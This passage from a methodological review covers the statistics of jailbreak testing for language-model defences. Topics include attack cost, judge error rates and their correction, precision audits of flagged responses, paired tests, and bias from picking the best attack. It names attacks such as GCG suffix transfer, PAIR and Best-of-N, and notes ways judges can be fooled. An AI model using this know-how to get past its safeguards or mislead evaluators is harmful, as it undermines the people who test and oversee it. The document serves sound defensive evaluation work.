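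Attackers can also do the compute-intensive part of an attack on a different model. Ehghaghi and colleagues optimised GCG suffixes on one open model, apparently a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters (the paper names a larger one elsewhere), and tried them on the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-8B. The suffixes succeeded on 15 per cent of the requests, and the success rate levelled off early despite further optimisation. This method took little compute, but in this test it was not an adequate replacement for attacking the target directly.

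### Whether a high cost counts as security

Ehghaghi and colleagues argue that defenders should aim to make attacks require more resources than realistic attackers have, rather than make them impossible. They compare this to the work factor in computer security, the effort needed to break a system. Anyone can break a cipher in principle by trying every key, but a good cipher has so many keys that nobody could finish. Nasr and colleagues were stricter and gave the twelve defences they evaluated no credit for increasing the resources an attack requires.

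A simple calculation shows where the two approaches differ. Suppose that a successful attack is worth $V$ to the attacker, costs $c$ to attempt and succeeds with probability $p$. A rational attacker goes ahead only if

$$pV > c.$$

Doubling the cost of an attack, $c$, deters the same attackers as halving its chance of success, $p$. But if the value of success, $V$, is so large that the attacker goes ahead in either case, doubling $c$ prevents nothing, while halving $p$ prevents half of the successful attacks. Raising the cost is therefore a reasonable defence against people with a passing interest in misusing a chatbot, but a weak one against a well-funded group that wants help with a weapon.

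The computing costs measured so far are also very low. Ehghaghi and colleagues report that a GCG run over 200 requests took 3 to 10 hours on one GPU, or roughly one to three minutes per request, and that the other two attacks took less than 20 seconds per request. If the GPU rents for two dollars an hour, even the slowest attack costs about 10 cents per request. A defence that made it 20 times as expensive would raise that to two dollars, whereas the best known attack on a cipher would cost more than anyone could pay.

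Any measured cost is also only an upper bound on the cost of the cheapest attack, since someone may later find a cheaper one. Ehghaghi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test attacks adapted to particular defences. Their case for deterrence is therefore strongest where many skilled people have already looked for cheaper attacks, as in the bounties.

The value of a break varies too. Cunningham and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 a set of difficult science questions in the disguised form that two jailbreaks require. Its accuracy fell from 74.2 per cent to 32.3 per cent with one jailbreak and 49 per cent with the other. An attacker who needs expert help may therefore get past the defence and still receive worse answers than an ordinary user. This lowers $V$ and can deter an attacker just as a higher cost would. But the drop differed between the two jailbreaks, and a later jailbreak might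 preserve more of the model's ability.

The AI Security Institute argues, more modestly, that defences that are expensive to break can delay when a dangerous capability becomes cheap and widely available, giving governments and other defenders time to prepare. The delay is temporary because less well-protected models eventually reach the same capability.

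## Errors by the judge that decides whether an attack succeeded

An ASR, a count of target calls and the hours before a first break all depend on the judge. For language models this is usually another model, because people can't read the many thousands of responses that a large test produces. It can make two kinds of mistake, flagging a failed attempt as a success or missing a real one. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that the judge flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failures that it flags. If a single response succeeds on a share $\alpha$ of requests, the measured rate will on average be

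$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{ASR}] = \mathrm{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha).$$

Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to show how two equally safe systems can get different scores from the same judge:

| | True success rate | TPR | FPR | Judge's accuracy | Expected ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 50% | 0.76 | 0.16 | 80% | 46% |
| System B | 50% | 0.90 | 0.30 | 80% | 60% |

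The judge is right 80 per cent of the time on both systems, but it is more likely to flag B's responses, whether or not they are harmful. This difference accounts for the whole 14-point gap, and readers could not tell if a paper reported only the judge's overall accuracy.

If the error rates are the same for both defences, subtracting one expected ASR from the other gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{ASR}_A]-\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{ASR}_B] = (\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR})(\alpha_A-\alpha_B).$$

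The defences are then still ranked correctly on average, provided TPR exceeds FPR, but the measured gap between them shrinks. The panel of judges in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) missed 16.4 per cent of hazardous responses and flagged 37.9 per cent of safe ones, so TPR − FPR is about 0.46. At those rates, a real difference of 10 points would appear as less than 5, and a perfectly safe system would have a measured attack success rate of about 38 per cent. The paper warns against treating its absolute rates as precise and grades systems against a fixed reference, which is meant to absorb part of the error. This works only if the judge errs about as often on the reference as on the system under test.

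A judge's error rate often differs between target models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a test in which two judges frequently misclassified one safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 as compliance but rarely made this mistake on other models. In the same test, a rule-based judge gave attack success rates of 24 per cent for Anthropic's Haiku model and 40 per cent for Sonnet, while a language-model judge gave 64 per cent for Haiku and 36 per cent for Sonnet. *MultiBreak* (2026) compared GPT-4.1-mini's verdicts with human labels on five target models and found especially low agreement on two of them, DeepSeek and Qwen3.

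### Correcting a measured rate

Solving the first formula for $\alpha$ gives a corrected estimate:

$$\hat\alpha = \frac{\mathrm{ASR}-\mathrm{FPR}}{\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR}}.$$

Epidemiologists have used this correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. It gives 50 per cent for both systems in the table, since $(0.46-0.16)/0.60$ and $(0.60-0.30)/0.60$ both equal 0.50.

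The tester has to estimate TPR and FPR from human-labelled responses, and the correction magnifies any error in these estimates. If a judge has a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.30, and the measured ASR is 36 per cent, the corrected rate is 10 per cent. The corrected rate would be 17 per cent if the FPR were 0.25, and 2 per cent if it were 0.35.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the approximate variance. With $n$ judged responses, and with human labels for $m_0$ failures and $m_1$ successes, it is

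$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\alpha) \approx \frac{\dfrac{\mathrm{ASR}(1-\mathrm{ASR})}{n} + (1-\hat\alpha)^2\,\dfrac{\mathrm{FPR}(1-\mathrm{FPR})}{m_0} + \hat\alpha^2\,\dfrac{\mathrm{TPR}(1-\mathrm{TPR})}{m_1}}{(\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR})^2}.$$

Only the first term shrinks as the judge scores more responses. In the example, 100 human labels of each kind leave a 95 per cent margin of about 13 points either side of the corrected 10 per cent, however large $n$ is. Nearly all of that margin comes from the FPR term, so when a defence is good, most of the human labels should go to failed attempts. Cutting the margin to 5 points would take about 750 labelled failures.

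The correction becomes unstable as TPR and FPR approach each other. If they are 0.55 and 0.45, an error of one percentage point in the measured ASR changes the corrected rate by ten points. If they are equal, the judge flags successes and failures at the same rate, so its verdicts contain no information about $\alpha$.

The tester could also ignore the judge and estimate the success rate from a random sample of human-labelled responses. Lee and colleagues work out when this is better than correcting the judge's rate, assuming the same number of labels either way and an unlimited supply of judged responses. If the judge is equally accurate on successes and failures, the correction is better by their formula only when that accuracy is above about 85 per cent. At 90 per cent accuracy, the true rate must also be between 17 and 83 per cent, and at 95 per cent, between 6 and 94 per cent. So even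 with a judge that is 95 per cent accurate, labelling responses directly is better for a defence with a true ASR of 5 per cent.

Measuring the judge's error rates once and reusing them for every system saves labels, but it can make a comparison less accurate. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives an example using two models' answers to biology exam questions. Gemma 3 was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but one judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting the verdicts with shared error rates put it 33 points behind, with a 95 per cent interval of 19 to 49 that excluded the true difference. The judge was much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones for Gemma (TPR − FPR of 0.09) than for Qwen (0.38). Using separate error rates for each model gave an interval that included the true difference, but it ran from 64 points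 behind to 53 ahead.

Fiedler recommends reporting TPR − FPR for each model, and the difference between the two models, before trusting any corrected comparison. He also tried PPI++, a method that starts from the human-labelled rate for each model and gives the judge's verdicts less weight when the judge is poor. PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead, but it estimated the gap at 14.9 points, with an interval that excluded the true gap of 4.8. Lee and colleagues point out that methods like this become biased if the share of successes in the labelled sample differs from the share in the test itself. Labelling a random sample of each system's responses would avoid this.

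### How false positives build up over many attempts

Suppose that a model never complies with a harmful request, and that the judge wrongly flags 1 per cent of its responses. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one in 100 attempts is

$$1-0.99^{100} = 63\%.$$

The model would have a measured ASR@100 of 63 per cent and a true one of zero. More generally, if each response really succeeds with probability $p$, the judge flags it with probability $\mathrm{TPR}\cdot p+\mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-p)$, and that probability is what accumulates. Two defences can change places as a result. Take a TPR of 0.9 for both:

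| | Real success per response | FPR | True ASR@100 | Measured ASR@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defence A | 0% | 1% | 0% | 63% |
| Defence B | 0.5% | 0.1% | 39% | 42% |

The judge is at least 99 per cent accurate on single responses from either defence, but its errors make a perfect defence look worse than one that fails on 39 per cent of requests.

In practice, a judge's mistakes are not fully independent. If the judge were always wrong about one request in 100 and never about the others, the measured ASR@100 would stay at 1 per cent. But Nguyen and colleagues checked repeated responses to unaltered requests by hand and found that mistakes do build up over repeated attempts.

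A false positive can also hide a real success, because Best-of-N stops at the first flagged response and never makes the later attempts that might have worked. Hughes and colleagues therefore ignored flagged responses that had 50 words or fewer, or that differed from the request by no more than eight words. These filters catch common mistakes but also discard the occasional short answer that does comply.

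The share of flagged responses that are real successes is the judge's precision:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\mathrm{TPR}\cdot p}{\mathrm{TPR}\cdot p+\mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-p)}.$$

If a judge has a true positive rate of 0.9 and a false positive rate of 0.01, and three of 1,000 responses are real successes, only about 21 per cent of the responses it flags are real successes. A judge that looks excellent in ordinary validation can therefore be wrong about four in five of its flags when an attack makes thousands of attempts and nearly all of them fail.

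### An audit of flagged responses

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) measured precision on real attacks. The researchers took 100 HarmBench requests and four open models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. They ran plain repeated requests, GCG, PAIR, Best-of-N and GCG-REINFORCE, a version of GCG that uses a judge's scores to guide its search. A judge called StrongREJECT screened the responses, and people then rated 6,642 of those it had flagged, from 1 for a clear refusal to 5 for full compliance. Ratings of 3 (partial compliance) and above counted as harmful. By the paper's counts, only 1,437 of the flagged responses were harmful, or 22 per cent. (It prints the percentages for harmful and harmless the other way round, but it also says that higher ratings were rarer.)

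Four other judges then classified a subset of 2,746 responses, half of them harmful. Their average accuracy is given as 53 per cent in one place and 57 per cent in another, where guessing would give 50 per cent. The HarmBench classifier correctly classified 45 per cent of Llama-3.1-8B's responses to plain requests and 58 per cent of those from the 27-billion-parameter Gemma. Changing the score at which a response is flagged would not have helped much. On Llama's responses, a judge called JailJudge scored a random harmful response higher than a random harmless one between 48 and 64 per cent of the time, depending on the attack.

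In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest ASR of all the attacks, but the lowest after the researchers multiplied each ASR by the judge's precision. Its lead therefore came from false positives. But multiplying by precision is right only if each broken request has a single flagged response. If a request has ten flagged responses, and each has an independent 20 per cent chance of being a real success, the chance that at least one is real is $1-0.8^{10}$, or 89 per cent. An attacker who reads the responses can carry on after a false positive, which is easy with Best-of-N, so the corrected rank may well understate the attack's strength in practice.

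The audit also found that flagged responses were no more harmful late in an attack's search than early on. This is only weak evidence that the search achieves nothing. Screening had already removed most refusals, and the search may work by overcoming refusals. The paper suggests this explanation.

### What accuracy near chance means

Screening made the sample hard to judge. StrongREJECT had already wrongly flagged every harmless response in it, so other judges built for the same job were likely to make the same mistake. Suppose a test produces 1,000 responses, 900 are refusals that any judge recognises, and StrongREJECT flags the other 100. A second judge that classifies only 53 of those 100 correctly still classifies about 95 per cent of all the responses correctly.

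On a sample that is half harmful, the true positive rate minus the false positive rate (TPR − FPR) equals twice the accuracy minus one, which here is 0.06 or 0.14. For responses like these, a second automated judge is therefore almost useless for checking the first judge's flags, so people have to check them. The result does not mean that judges guess at random on a complete test.

The audit also does not measure missed successes, because nobody labelled the responses that StrongREJECT had marked as safe. According to the paper, labelling them would have used most of the budget on obvious refusals. Without those labels, however, one cannot calculate StrongREJECT's TPR or FPR, and multiplying by precision can only lower an ASR. If a defence changed a model's style so that the judge marked its harmful answers as safe, the audit would not detect the error.

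Earlier validations found much higher accuracy. *JailbreakBench* (2024) compared six judges with the majority vote of three experts on 300 harmful and harmless examples. The HarmBench classifier agreed with the experts on 78.3 per cent of the examples, and Llama Guard 2 agreed on 87.7 per cent. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) tested six judges on two sets of human labels. On 400 responses that included refusals, the HarmBench classifier was 88.3 per cent accurate and the best judge, JADES, was 92.3 per cent accurate. On 330 responses with refusals removed, JADES was 95.2 per cent accurate.

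That last figure suggests that removing refusals does not by itself reduce judges to chance accuracy. However, the attack had failed in 257 of the 330 responses, so a judge that never flagged anything would have been 78 per cent accurate. JailbreakBench's judge was 85.5 per cent accurate on this set, but only 64.7 per cent of its flags were correct. The responses also all came from GPT-4o mini, whereas the audit used open models and attacks such as GCG that can produce garbled text.

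Definitions of success also differ. The audit's raters counted instructions as harmful if the model was trying to comply, even if the instructions would fail in practice. StrongREJECT's standard scoring measures how specific and convincing a response is, and another judge that Mu tested requires a sufficiently complete answer. A better judge would therefore not remove all disagreement with people, because some of it is about what counts as success.

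### Checking the judge

The audit recommends collecting several flagged responses per request instead of stopping at the first. This helps if the judge's mistakes are independent, but not if it misreads every response to a request in the same way. A tester can remove false positives more reliably by having a person read each flagged response and continuing the attack until the person confirms one. At a precision of 20 per cent, that takes about five readings per broken request, or some 800 for 159 requests if all of them break. Requests that never break can take many more, because the person has to read every false positive.

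Finding missed successes requires labels for responses that the judge did not flag. *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* (2026) checked for both kinds of error with only 250 human labels. A person labelled responses from four versions of an experiment, drawn from every band of the judge's scores, with extra ones near the threshold, where a small change in score flips the verdict. With each band weighted by its true size, using human labels instead of the judge's changed the ASR by between −3.4 and +7.2 points. None of the main orderings changed, although the judge agreed with the person on only 80 per cent of the sample.

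A mediocre judge can thus support a comparison if its errors affect both sides about equally, but the tester needs labels from both sides to check this. Comparing defences therefore requires labelling a sample from each one, as Chouldechova and colleagues recommend for target systems and for attacks. Labels from the undefended model are a poor substitute. Circuit Breakers, for example, trains a model to produce meaningless text when a request is unsafe, and a judge may classify such text quite differently from an ordinary refusal. *A Coin Flip for Safety* did not test any defence of this kind.

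Human labels contain errors too. For *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), reviewers who saw neither verdict rechecked all 84 responses on which the judge and the first human label disagreed. They agreed with the judge on 18. They did not recheck the responses on which the judge and the first label agreed, so the review could only raise the judge's measured accuracy, and it left in any mistakes that both had made.

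Another remedy is to drop the requests on which judges make the most errors. ReliableBench, a test set released with the audit, keeps the 41 of 100 requests on which judges were most accurate, which raises average accuracy to 70 per cent. Part of that gain is probably luck, because the researchers chose the requests using the same labels they then used to measure accuracy. The narrower set also changes what is being estimated. If subtle propaganda is harder to judge than explicit violence, as the researchers suggest, removing the hard requests will favour a defence that handles violence well and propaganda badly.

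Panels of judges help less than one might hope. If three judges are each right 80 per cent of the time and err independently, their majority verdict is right 90 per cent of the time, and all three are wrong together less than 1 per cent of the time. In the audit, however, the judges tended to make the same mistakes, and on some requests they agreed almost unanimously and were mostly wrong. Three of the judges were right on 51 to 59 per cent of responses overall, but on only 17 to 30 per cent of the responses that all the other judges got wrong. Disagreement within a panel is still an easy way to pick out responses for a person to read, as long as the person also reads a sample of those on which the judges agreed.

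## Testing whether one defence is better than another

Suppose an attack breaks defence A on 20 of 200 requests and defence B on 30, and people have checked every verdict. The ASRs are 10 and 15 per cent, and need no correction for the judge's errors. With another 200 requests of the same kind, B might have had the lower ASR.

### An interval for each defence

The textbook 95 per cent interval for a rate $\hat p$ measured on $n$ requests is $\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$. It relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent results roughly follows a bell curve. If the attack never succeeds, $\hat p$ is zero and the interval has no width, which would mean the tester was certain that the true rate is zero.

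The Wilson interval avoids this by including every true rate that would put the observed one within 1.96 standard errors, with the standard error calculated from the true rate instead of the observed one. With $z = 1.96$ it runs between

$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}.$$

This gives 6.6 to 14.9 per cent for A and 10.7 to 20.6 per cent for B. The textbook interval for A is similar, at 5.8 to 14.2 per cent.

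Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends standard errors based on the central limit theorem for tests of language models. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, object that many specialised test sets are too small for this method. In their simulations with 100 questions, textbook intervals with a nominal level of 95 per cent contained the true rate only 92.5 per cent of the time. Wilson intervals came close to their nominal level even with small samples, as did Bayesian intervals calculated by treating all true rates as equally likely and then updating on the data.

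The Clopper–Pearson interval, often called exact, is guaranteed to contain the true rate at least 95 per cent of the time, whatever that rate is. For A it runs from 6.2 to 15.0 per cent. Bowyer and colleagues generally prefer the Wilson interval because the exact interval is usually wider than it needs to be. But the Wilson interval can contain the true rate less than 95 per cent of the time when that rate is very low. If an attack succeeds on 0.05 per cent of requests, there is about a 10 per cent chance of at least one success in a test of 200 requests, and the Wilson interval then starts at 0.09 per cent or higher and misses the true rate.

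The exact interval is therefore the better choice when somebody will rely on the guarantee itself, as in a release rule that a company fixed in advance or a certificate that depends on a majority vote, like SmoothLLM's. Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) calculate in *Breaking the Assumptions* that even if every copy of a prompt gets the same verdict, the exact interval supports a majority only when there are at least six copies.

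### Pairing the results by request

The intervals for A and B overlap between 10.7 and 14.9 per cent, which many readers would take to mean that the difference could be chance. But both defences faced the same 200 requests, so the tester can compare them request by request:

| | B broken | B not broken | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A broken | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| A not broken | 12 | 168 | 180 |
| Total | 30 | 170 | 200 |

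On 186 requests the defences had the same result, so these requests don't favour either one. On the other 14, A did better 12 times and B twice. If the defences were equally good, each of the 14 would be as likely to favour A as B, like the toss of a coin. McNemar's exact test calculates the chance of a split at least as uneven as 12 to 2, in either direction:

$$p = 2\times\frac{\binom{14}{0}+\binom{14}{1}+\binom{14}{2}}{2^{14}} = \frac{212}{16{,}384} \approx 0.013.$$

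A is significantly better at the usual threshold of 0.05, but a test that ignores the pairing gives a $p$ of about 0.13. The 95 per cent interval for the difference is 1.4 to 8.6 percentage points with pairing and −1.5 to 11.5 without it.

The two methods disagree because each separate interval allows for the chance that the test set contained unusually easy or hard requests. Such a test set would have raised or lowered both ASRs together, so the effect largely cancels out of the difference. How much cancels depends on how many requests broke both defences. If only three had done so, with 17 breaking only A and 27 only B, the ASRs would still be 10 and 15 per cent, but McNemar's test would give a $p$ of about 0.17. A reader who knows only the two ASRs can't tell these cases apart, so testers should publish the result for every request.

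Pratap and colleagues ran six defences on six open models. For the five defences tested on single prompts, they compared ASRs with unpaired tests, although most of these comparisons used the same 100 prompts. SmoothLLM lowered the ASR on IBM's Granite 4.1 from 56 to 49 per cent, and the unpaired test gave a $p$ of about 0.32. If SmoothLLM stopped seven attacks and let no new ones through, a paired test would give 0.016. If it stopped 25 and let 18 new ones through, the paired test would give about 0.36. Their conclusion that the improvement is not significant may well be right, but it depends on how many attacks SmoothLLM stopped and how many new ones it let through, which can't be worked out from the two rates.

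*EvoSafeHarness* (2026) used the pairing to compare its defence for AI agents with no defence on the same attack tasks. McNemar's test found a significant reduction in 13 of 15 set-ups with 70 tasks each, while the separate Wilson intervals were clearly apart in 11. Pairing can't help if an attack always fails under both conditions. In one comparison in *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026), which measures how many refusals a guardrail is responsible for, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had an ASR of zero under both conditions, so there were no differing results for the test to use.

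### More requests or more attempts

Suppose the tester makes 50 attempts at each of the 200 requests, and every attempt succeeds on 20 of the requests and fails on the other 180. The tester then has 10,000 responses, of which 1,000 are successes. Treating them as independent trials gives a standard error of 0.3 percentage points. But the 49 extra attempts at each request only repeated the first result, so the true standard error is still 2.1 points, as it was with one attempt per request. The unit of analysis is therefore the request, and the tester should first reduce the attempts at each one to a single number, such as the share that succeeded.

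Miller separates the two sources of variation. Let $p_i$ be the chance that one attempt at request $i$ succeeds. With $N$ independent requests and $K$ attempts at each, the variance of the average success rate is

$$\frac{1}{N}\left(V_{\text{req}}+\frac{V_{\text{att}}}{K}\right),$$

where $V_{\text{req}}$ is the variance of $p_i$ between requests and $V_{\text{att}}$ is the average of $p_i(1-p_i)$, the variance between attempts at the same request. More requests reduce both parts, while more attempts reduce only the second. If the values of $p_i$ are spread evenly between 0 and 1, $V_{\text{req}}$ is 1/12 and $V_{\text{att}}$ is 1/6. Going from one attempt to two then cuts the variance by a third and going to four cuts it by half, but no number of attempts can cut it by more than two-thirds.

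With a fixed total of $T = NK$ responses, the variance is $(K V_{\text{req}} + V_{\text{att}})/T$. This is smallest when $K = 1$, so the tester should use as many different requests as possible. Requests are expensive, however, if experts have to write and check them. If a new request costs $c$ times as much as an attempt, the most precise estimate for the money comes from about

$$K = \sqrt{c\,\frac{V_{\text{att}}}{V_{\text{req}}}}$$

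attempts per request. With the variances above and $c = 50$, that is ten. This calculation is for the success rate of a single attempt. For ASR@100 each request needs 100 attempts just to produce one result, unless the tester extrapolates from fewer.

Extra attempts are more useful in a paired comparison, because pairing removes much of the variation between requests but none of the randomness in the two defences' responses. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared pairs of models on many tests of ability and found that this randomness was usually the larger part of the remaining noise. For a typical pair on a coding test with 164 problems, the smallest difference that an unpaired comparison with one answer per problem could establish was about 12 percentage points. Either pairing or averaging over many answers lowered this to 8 points, and doing both lowered it to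 between 2 and 4. Wang's data don't include attacks, and this randomness could matter less for a defence that almost always refuses some requests and almost never refuses others.

Repeating a whole test with several random seeds measures only the variation between attempts. In the example with 20 requests that always break, every seed would give an ASR of 10 per cent. A tester who used the spread between seeds as the margin of error would report no uncertainty, although a new set of requests could easily have given 8 or 13 per cent. When training the defence is also random, a claim that one training method is better than another needs several models trained with each method, using different seeds. A claim about one released model needs only that model.

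Miller advises against lowering the temperature to zero to remove the randomness, because this changes the model being tested and can increase the variation between requests. A model that complies with a request 60 per cent of the time at its normal temperature may comply every time at zero, and one that complies 40 per cent of the time may never do so. In his example with evenly spread probabilities, setting the temperature to zero triples the variance between questions, from 1/12 to 1/4, and repeating the same questions can't reduce it.

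The variance also determines how many requests a test needs. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference $\delta$ at the 0.05 level, the number is about

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,V}{\delta^2},$$

where $V$ is the variance of the difference between the two defences' results on one request. In the comparison of A and B, $V$ is about 0.0675, so detecting a true difference of 5 points takes about 210 requests. Without pairing it would take about 680 for each defence. Detecting a difference of 2 points with the same $V$ would take about 1,300 requests, far more than HarmBench contains.

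In his example, Miller calculates that 969 questions are needed for a difference of 3 points, but he seems to have made a mistake. He assumes that each model's scores have a variance of 1/12 and that the two models' scores have a correlation of 0.5. The variance of their difference is then 1/12, not the 1/9 he uses, so the answer is about 730 questions.

### Related requests

All these calculations assume that the requests are independent, but test sets often contain several versions of one request, or several attacks on one task. Suppose that the 12 requests that broke only B are four wordings each of three underlying requests, and that the two that broke only A are wordings of a fourth. Counting each underlying request once, three broke only B and one broke only A, and the exact test gives a $p$ of 0.63.

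Social scientists handle this problem with clustered standard errors, which treat related questions as partly repeating one another. A group counts as one observation if its questions always have the same result, and the standard error is the ordinary one if their results are unrelated. On a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found that the clustered standard error was 1.34 points, about three times the ordinary one of 0.44. Ignoring the groups there shrank the standard error as much as having about nine times as many questions would.

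Clustered standard errors need a fair number of groups. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, the standard errors were too small when there was little data, and only a Bayesian model of the groups gave accurate intervals throughout. The comparison somewhat favoured the Bayesian model, because the data were simulated from the model it assumed.

### Ranks and many defences at once

When there are more than two defences, the bootstrap can estimate how reliable their ranking is. The tester draws 200 requests at random from the original 200, allowing the same request to be drawn more than once, and ranks the defences on this new sample. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95 per cent of a defence's ranks form an interval for its rank.

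Each draw has to take a request together with its results for every defence. When requests are resampled this way, A ranks ahead of B more than 99 per cent of the time. Drawing separate requests for each defence would put A ahead only a little over 92 per cent of the time. If the requests are related, the tester should draw whole groups. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) did this with ten sources of attacks to compare two monitors, each used alongside a guardrail. On average, one monitor stopped an extra 7.4 per cent of the attacks and the other an extra 10.0 per cent, with overlapping intervals. The paper has no interval for the difference, so it does not claim that either monitor is better. That is right given those figures, but as with A and B, the overlap alone doesn't rule out a real difference. Ten groups is also very few for a bootstrap.

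A leaderboard with one margin of error per defence can't fully replace paired comparisons. Wang describes two similar models compared with a very different baseline. The difference between either model and the baseline varies a lot between samples of questions, while the difference between the two models hardly varies. Margins of error based on the baseline would make the two models look indistinguishable. The same could happen with two versions of one filter compared with an undefended model. On the ability tests Wang examined, the margins were similar for most pairs of comparable models, so a single figure worked reasonably well, but this would need to be checked for defences.

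The more defences a tester compares, the more differences will look significant by chance. Seven models make 21 pairs, so if all seven were equally good, an average of about one pair would have a $p$ below 0.05. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) tested 21 pairs without correcting for this and found 14 significant differences. Most are probably real, since chance alone would produce far fewer, but the borderline ones are less certain than their $p$-values suggest.

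The Holm–Bonferroni method keeps the chance of any false finding at or below 5 per cent. With $m$ tests, it compares the smallest $p$-value with $0.05/m$, the next with $0.05/(m-1)$, and so on, stopping at the first that exceeds its threshold. The comparison of A and B, with a $p$ of 0.013, would pass if it were the most significant of three tests ($0.05/3 \approx 0.017$) but narrowly fail if it were the most significant of four ($0.05/4 = 0.0125$). *Smarter Saboteurs, Better Fixers* (2026) used this correction in its study of teams of AI agents with a malicious member. In one comparison, the team with the saboteur did better than the team without one, with an uncorrected $p$ of 0.021. Ten independent tests have about a 19 per cent chance of producing at least one $p$-value that low when nothing differs.

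Correcting for multiple comparisons also matters for claims that a defence does harm. Pratap and colleagues report that 11 of their 30 combinations of model and defence had a higher ASR than the undefended model, but they did not correct for this. The largest increase was under SmoothLLM on Microsoft's Phi-4, from 24 to 38 per cent. An unpaired test on 100 prompts gives a $p$ of about 0.03, but the smallest of 30 $p$-values would have to be below about 0.0017. A paired test might give a value that low. If SmoothLLM let through 14 attacks that had failed without it, and stopped none that had succeeded, $p$ would be about 0.0001.

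A tester who wants to avoid a large correction for multiple comparisons can choose a few comparisons in advance, such as each new defence against the current best, and treat the rest as exploratory.

### The best of many attacks

The calculations so far assume that the tester chose one attack beforehand, but testers often run many attacks on a defence and report the one that did best. Suppose 20 attacks each have a true ASR of 30 per cent, and the tester runs them all on the same 200 requests. Some will score above 30 per cent by luck, and others below. If their errors are independent, the best score will be about 36 per cent on average, which overstates the true ASR by 6 percentage points. The overstatement is smaller if the attacks tend to succeed on the same requests, because their errors are then correlated.

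But a finite suite of attacks also tends to understate how often the strongest permitted attack would succeed. If an untried attack would succeed on 60 per cent of requests, the figure of 36 per cent is too high for the attack reported and too low for the strongest one permitted. The two errors don't reliably cancel, because the first depends on chance in the test and the second on which attacks were left out.

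The tester can correct the overstatement by holding out half the requests. The tester runs all 20 attacks on 100 requests, picks the highest-scoring one, and runs only that attack on the other 100. Its score there will be about 30 per cent on average, because the second half played no part in choosing it. To use all the data, the tester can then swap the halves, choose again and average the two results. Holding out requests is even more important when the attacker tunes one text to work on many requests, because the tuning tries far more than 20 variants. However, it does not correct for attacks missing from the suite.

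The error also arises when developers choose between versions of a defence. If 20 versions all have a true ASR of 30 per cent and the developers publish the lowest measured ASR, that figure will be about 24 per cent on average. *EvoSafeHarness*, which evolves its defences automatically for each model and kind of task, therefore also reports significance tests on held-out tasks.

Counting a request as broken if any of the 20 attacks succeeds does not cause this kind of overstatement. An attacker who can recognise a success can also try all 20 attacks on a new request and use whichever one works. The resulting rate is a fair estimate of that attacker's success rate, provided the report states that it allows 20 tries per request.

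Every defence in a comparison should face the same number of attacks. Suppose a tester runs 20 attacks on defence A and 5 on defence B, and every attack has a true attack success rate (ASR) of 30 per cent. The highest measured ASR averages about 36 per cent for A and 34 per cent for B, so A looks worse only because it was tested more times. A larger set of attacks is also more likely to include a really strong one, which adds to A's disadvantage. Using equal numbers removes most of this bias, but doesn't correct for differences in how well the attacks are tuned to each defence.

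### A common set of inputs

Some ASRs cover only inputs that the defended system handles correctly without an attack. For example, a detector can't be tricked into missing a malicious program that it would have missed anyway, so researchers attack only the programs that it catches. This gives each detector its own set of inputs.

Suppose that detector X catches 90 of 100 malicious programs, and an attack hides 27 of them, an ASR of 30 per cent. Detector Y catches only the 50 most obvious programs, all of which X also catches, and the attack hides 10 of them, an ASR of 20 per cent. Y's lower ASR makes it look more robust even if the attack hides only 5 of those 50 programs from X. X's ASR would then be higher because it also covers 40 harder programs, which Y failed to catch even before the attack.

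In *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, Li, Akil and Bertino (2026) compared nine versions of a Windows malware detector, one undefended and eight trained against attacks. They set each version's threshold so that all nine would wrongly flag the same small share of harmless programs. At these thresholds the versions caught different malware, so the researchers tested the attacks only on malware that all nine caught.

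The common set makes the ASRs comparable, but it can be small and unrepresentative. At the strictest threshold, it contained 54 of the 1,337 programs the researchers had collected for September 2024. Li and colleagues note that it contains only the malware that is easiest to detect, since the version that detects the least malware largely determines which programs are included. Adding one poor detector would therefore shrink the set and could change the scores of all the others.

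A defence can also have a low ASR on the common set and still be a poor detector. One type of attack, which rewrites the program file without changing what the program does, succeeded on 13 per cent of the common set against the undefended detector. One form of training reduced this to 5.1 per cent and another to 3.2 per cent. But the second form also lowered the share of malware detected when there was no attack by 32 to 44 percentage points, while the first lowered it by at most 4. A comparison based on ASR alone would favour the second form, although it would miss far more malware in ordinary use.

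One can also test every input and count those a defence gets wrong without an attack as failures, as robust accuracy does for image classifiers. In the example, X then misses 37 of 100 programs under attack and Y misses 60. The common set isolates the effect of the attack better.

Missing results raise the same problem for language models. When Pratap and colleagues tested a defence called Self-Denoised Smoothing, 43 of 600 conversations ended in software errors, and they calculated attack success rates from the rest. If the errors were more common on prompts that would have succeeded, the defence looks better than it is. A paired comparison would leave out the same prompts for the undefended model. The tester could then check how much the result changes if every missing conversation counts as a successful attack.

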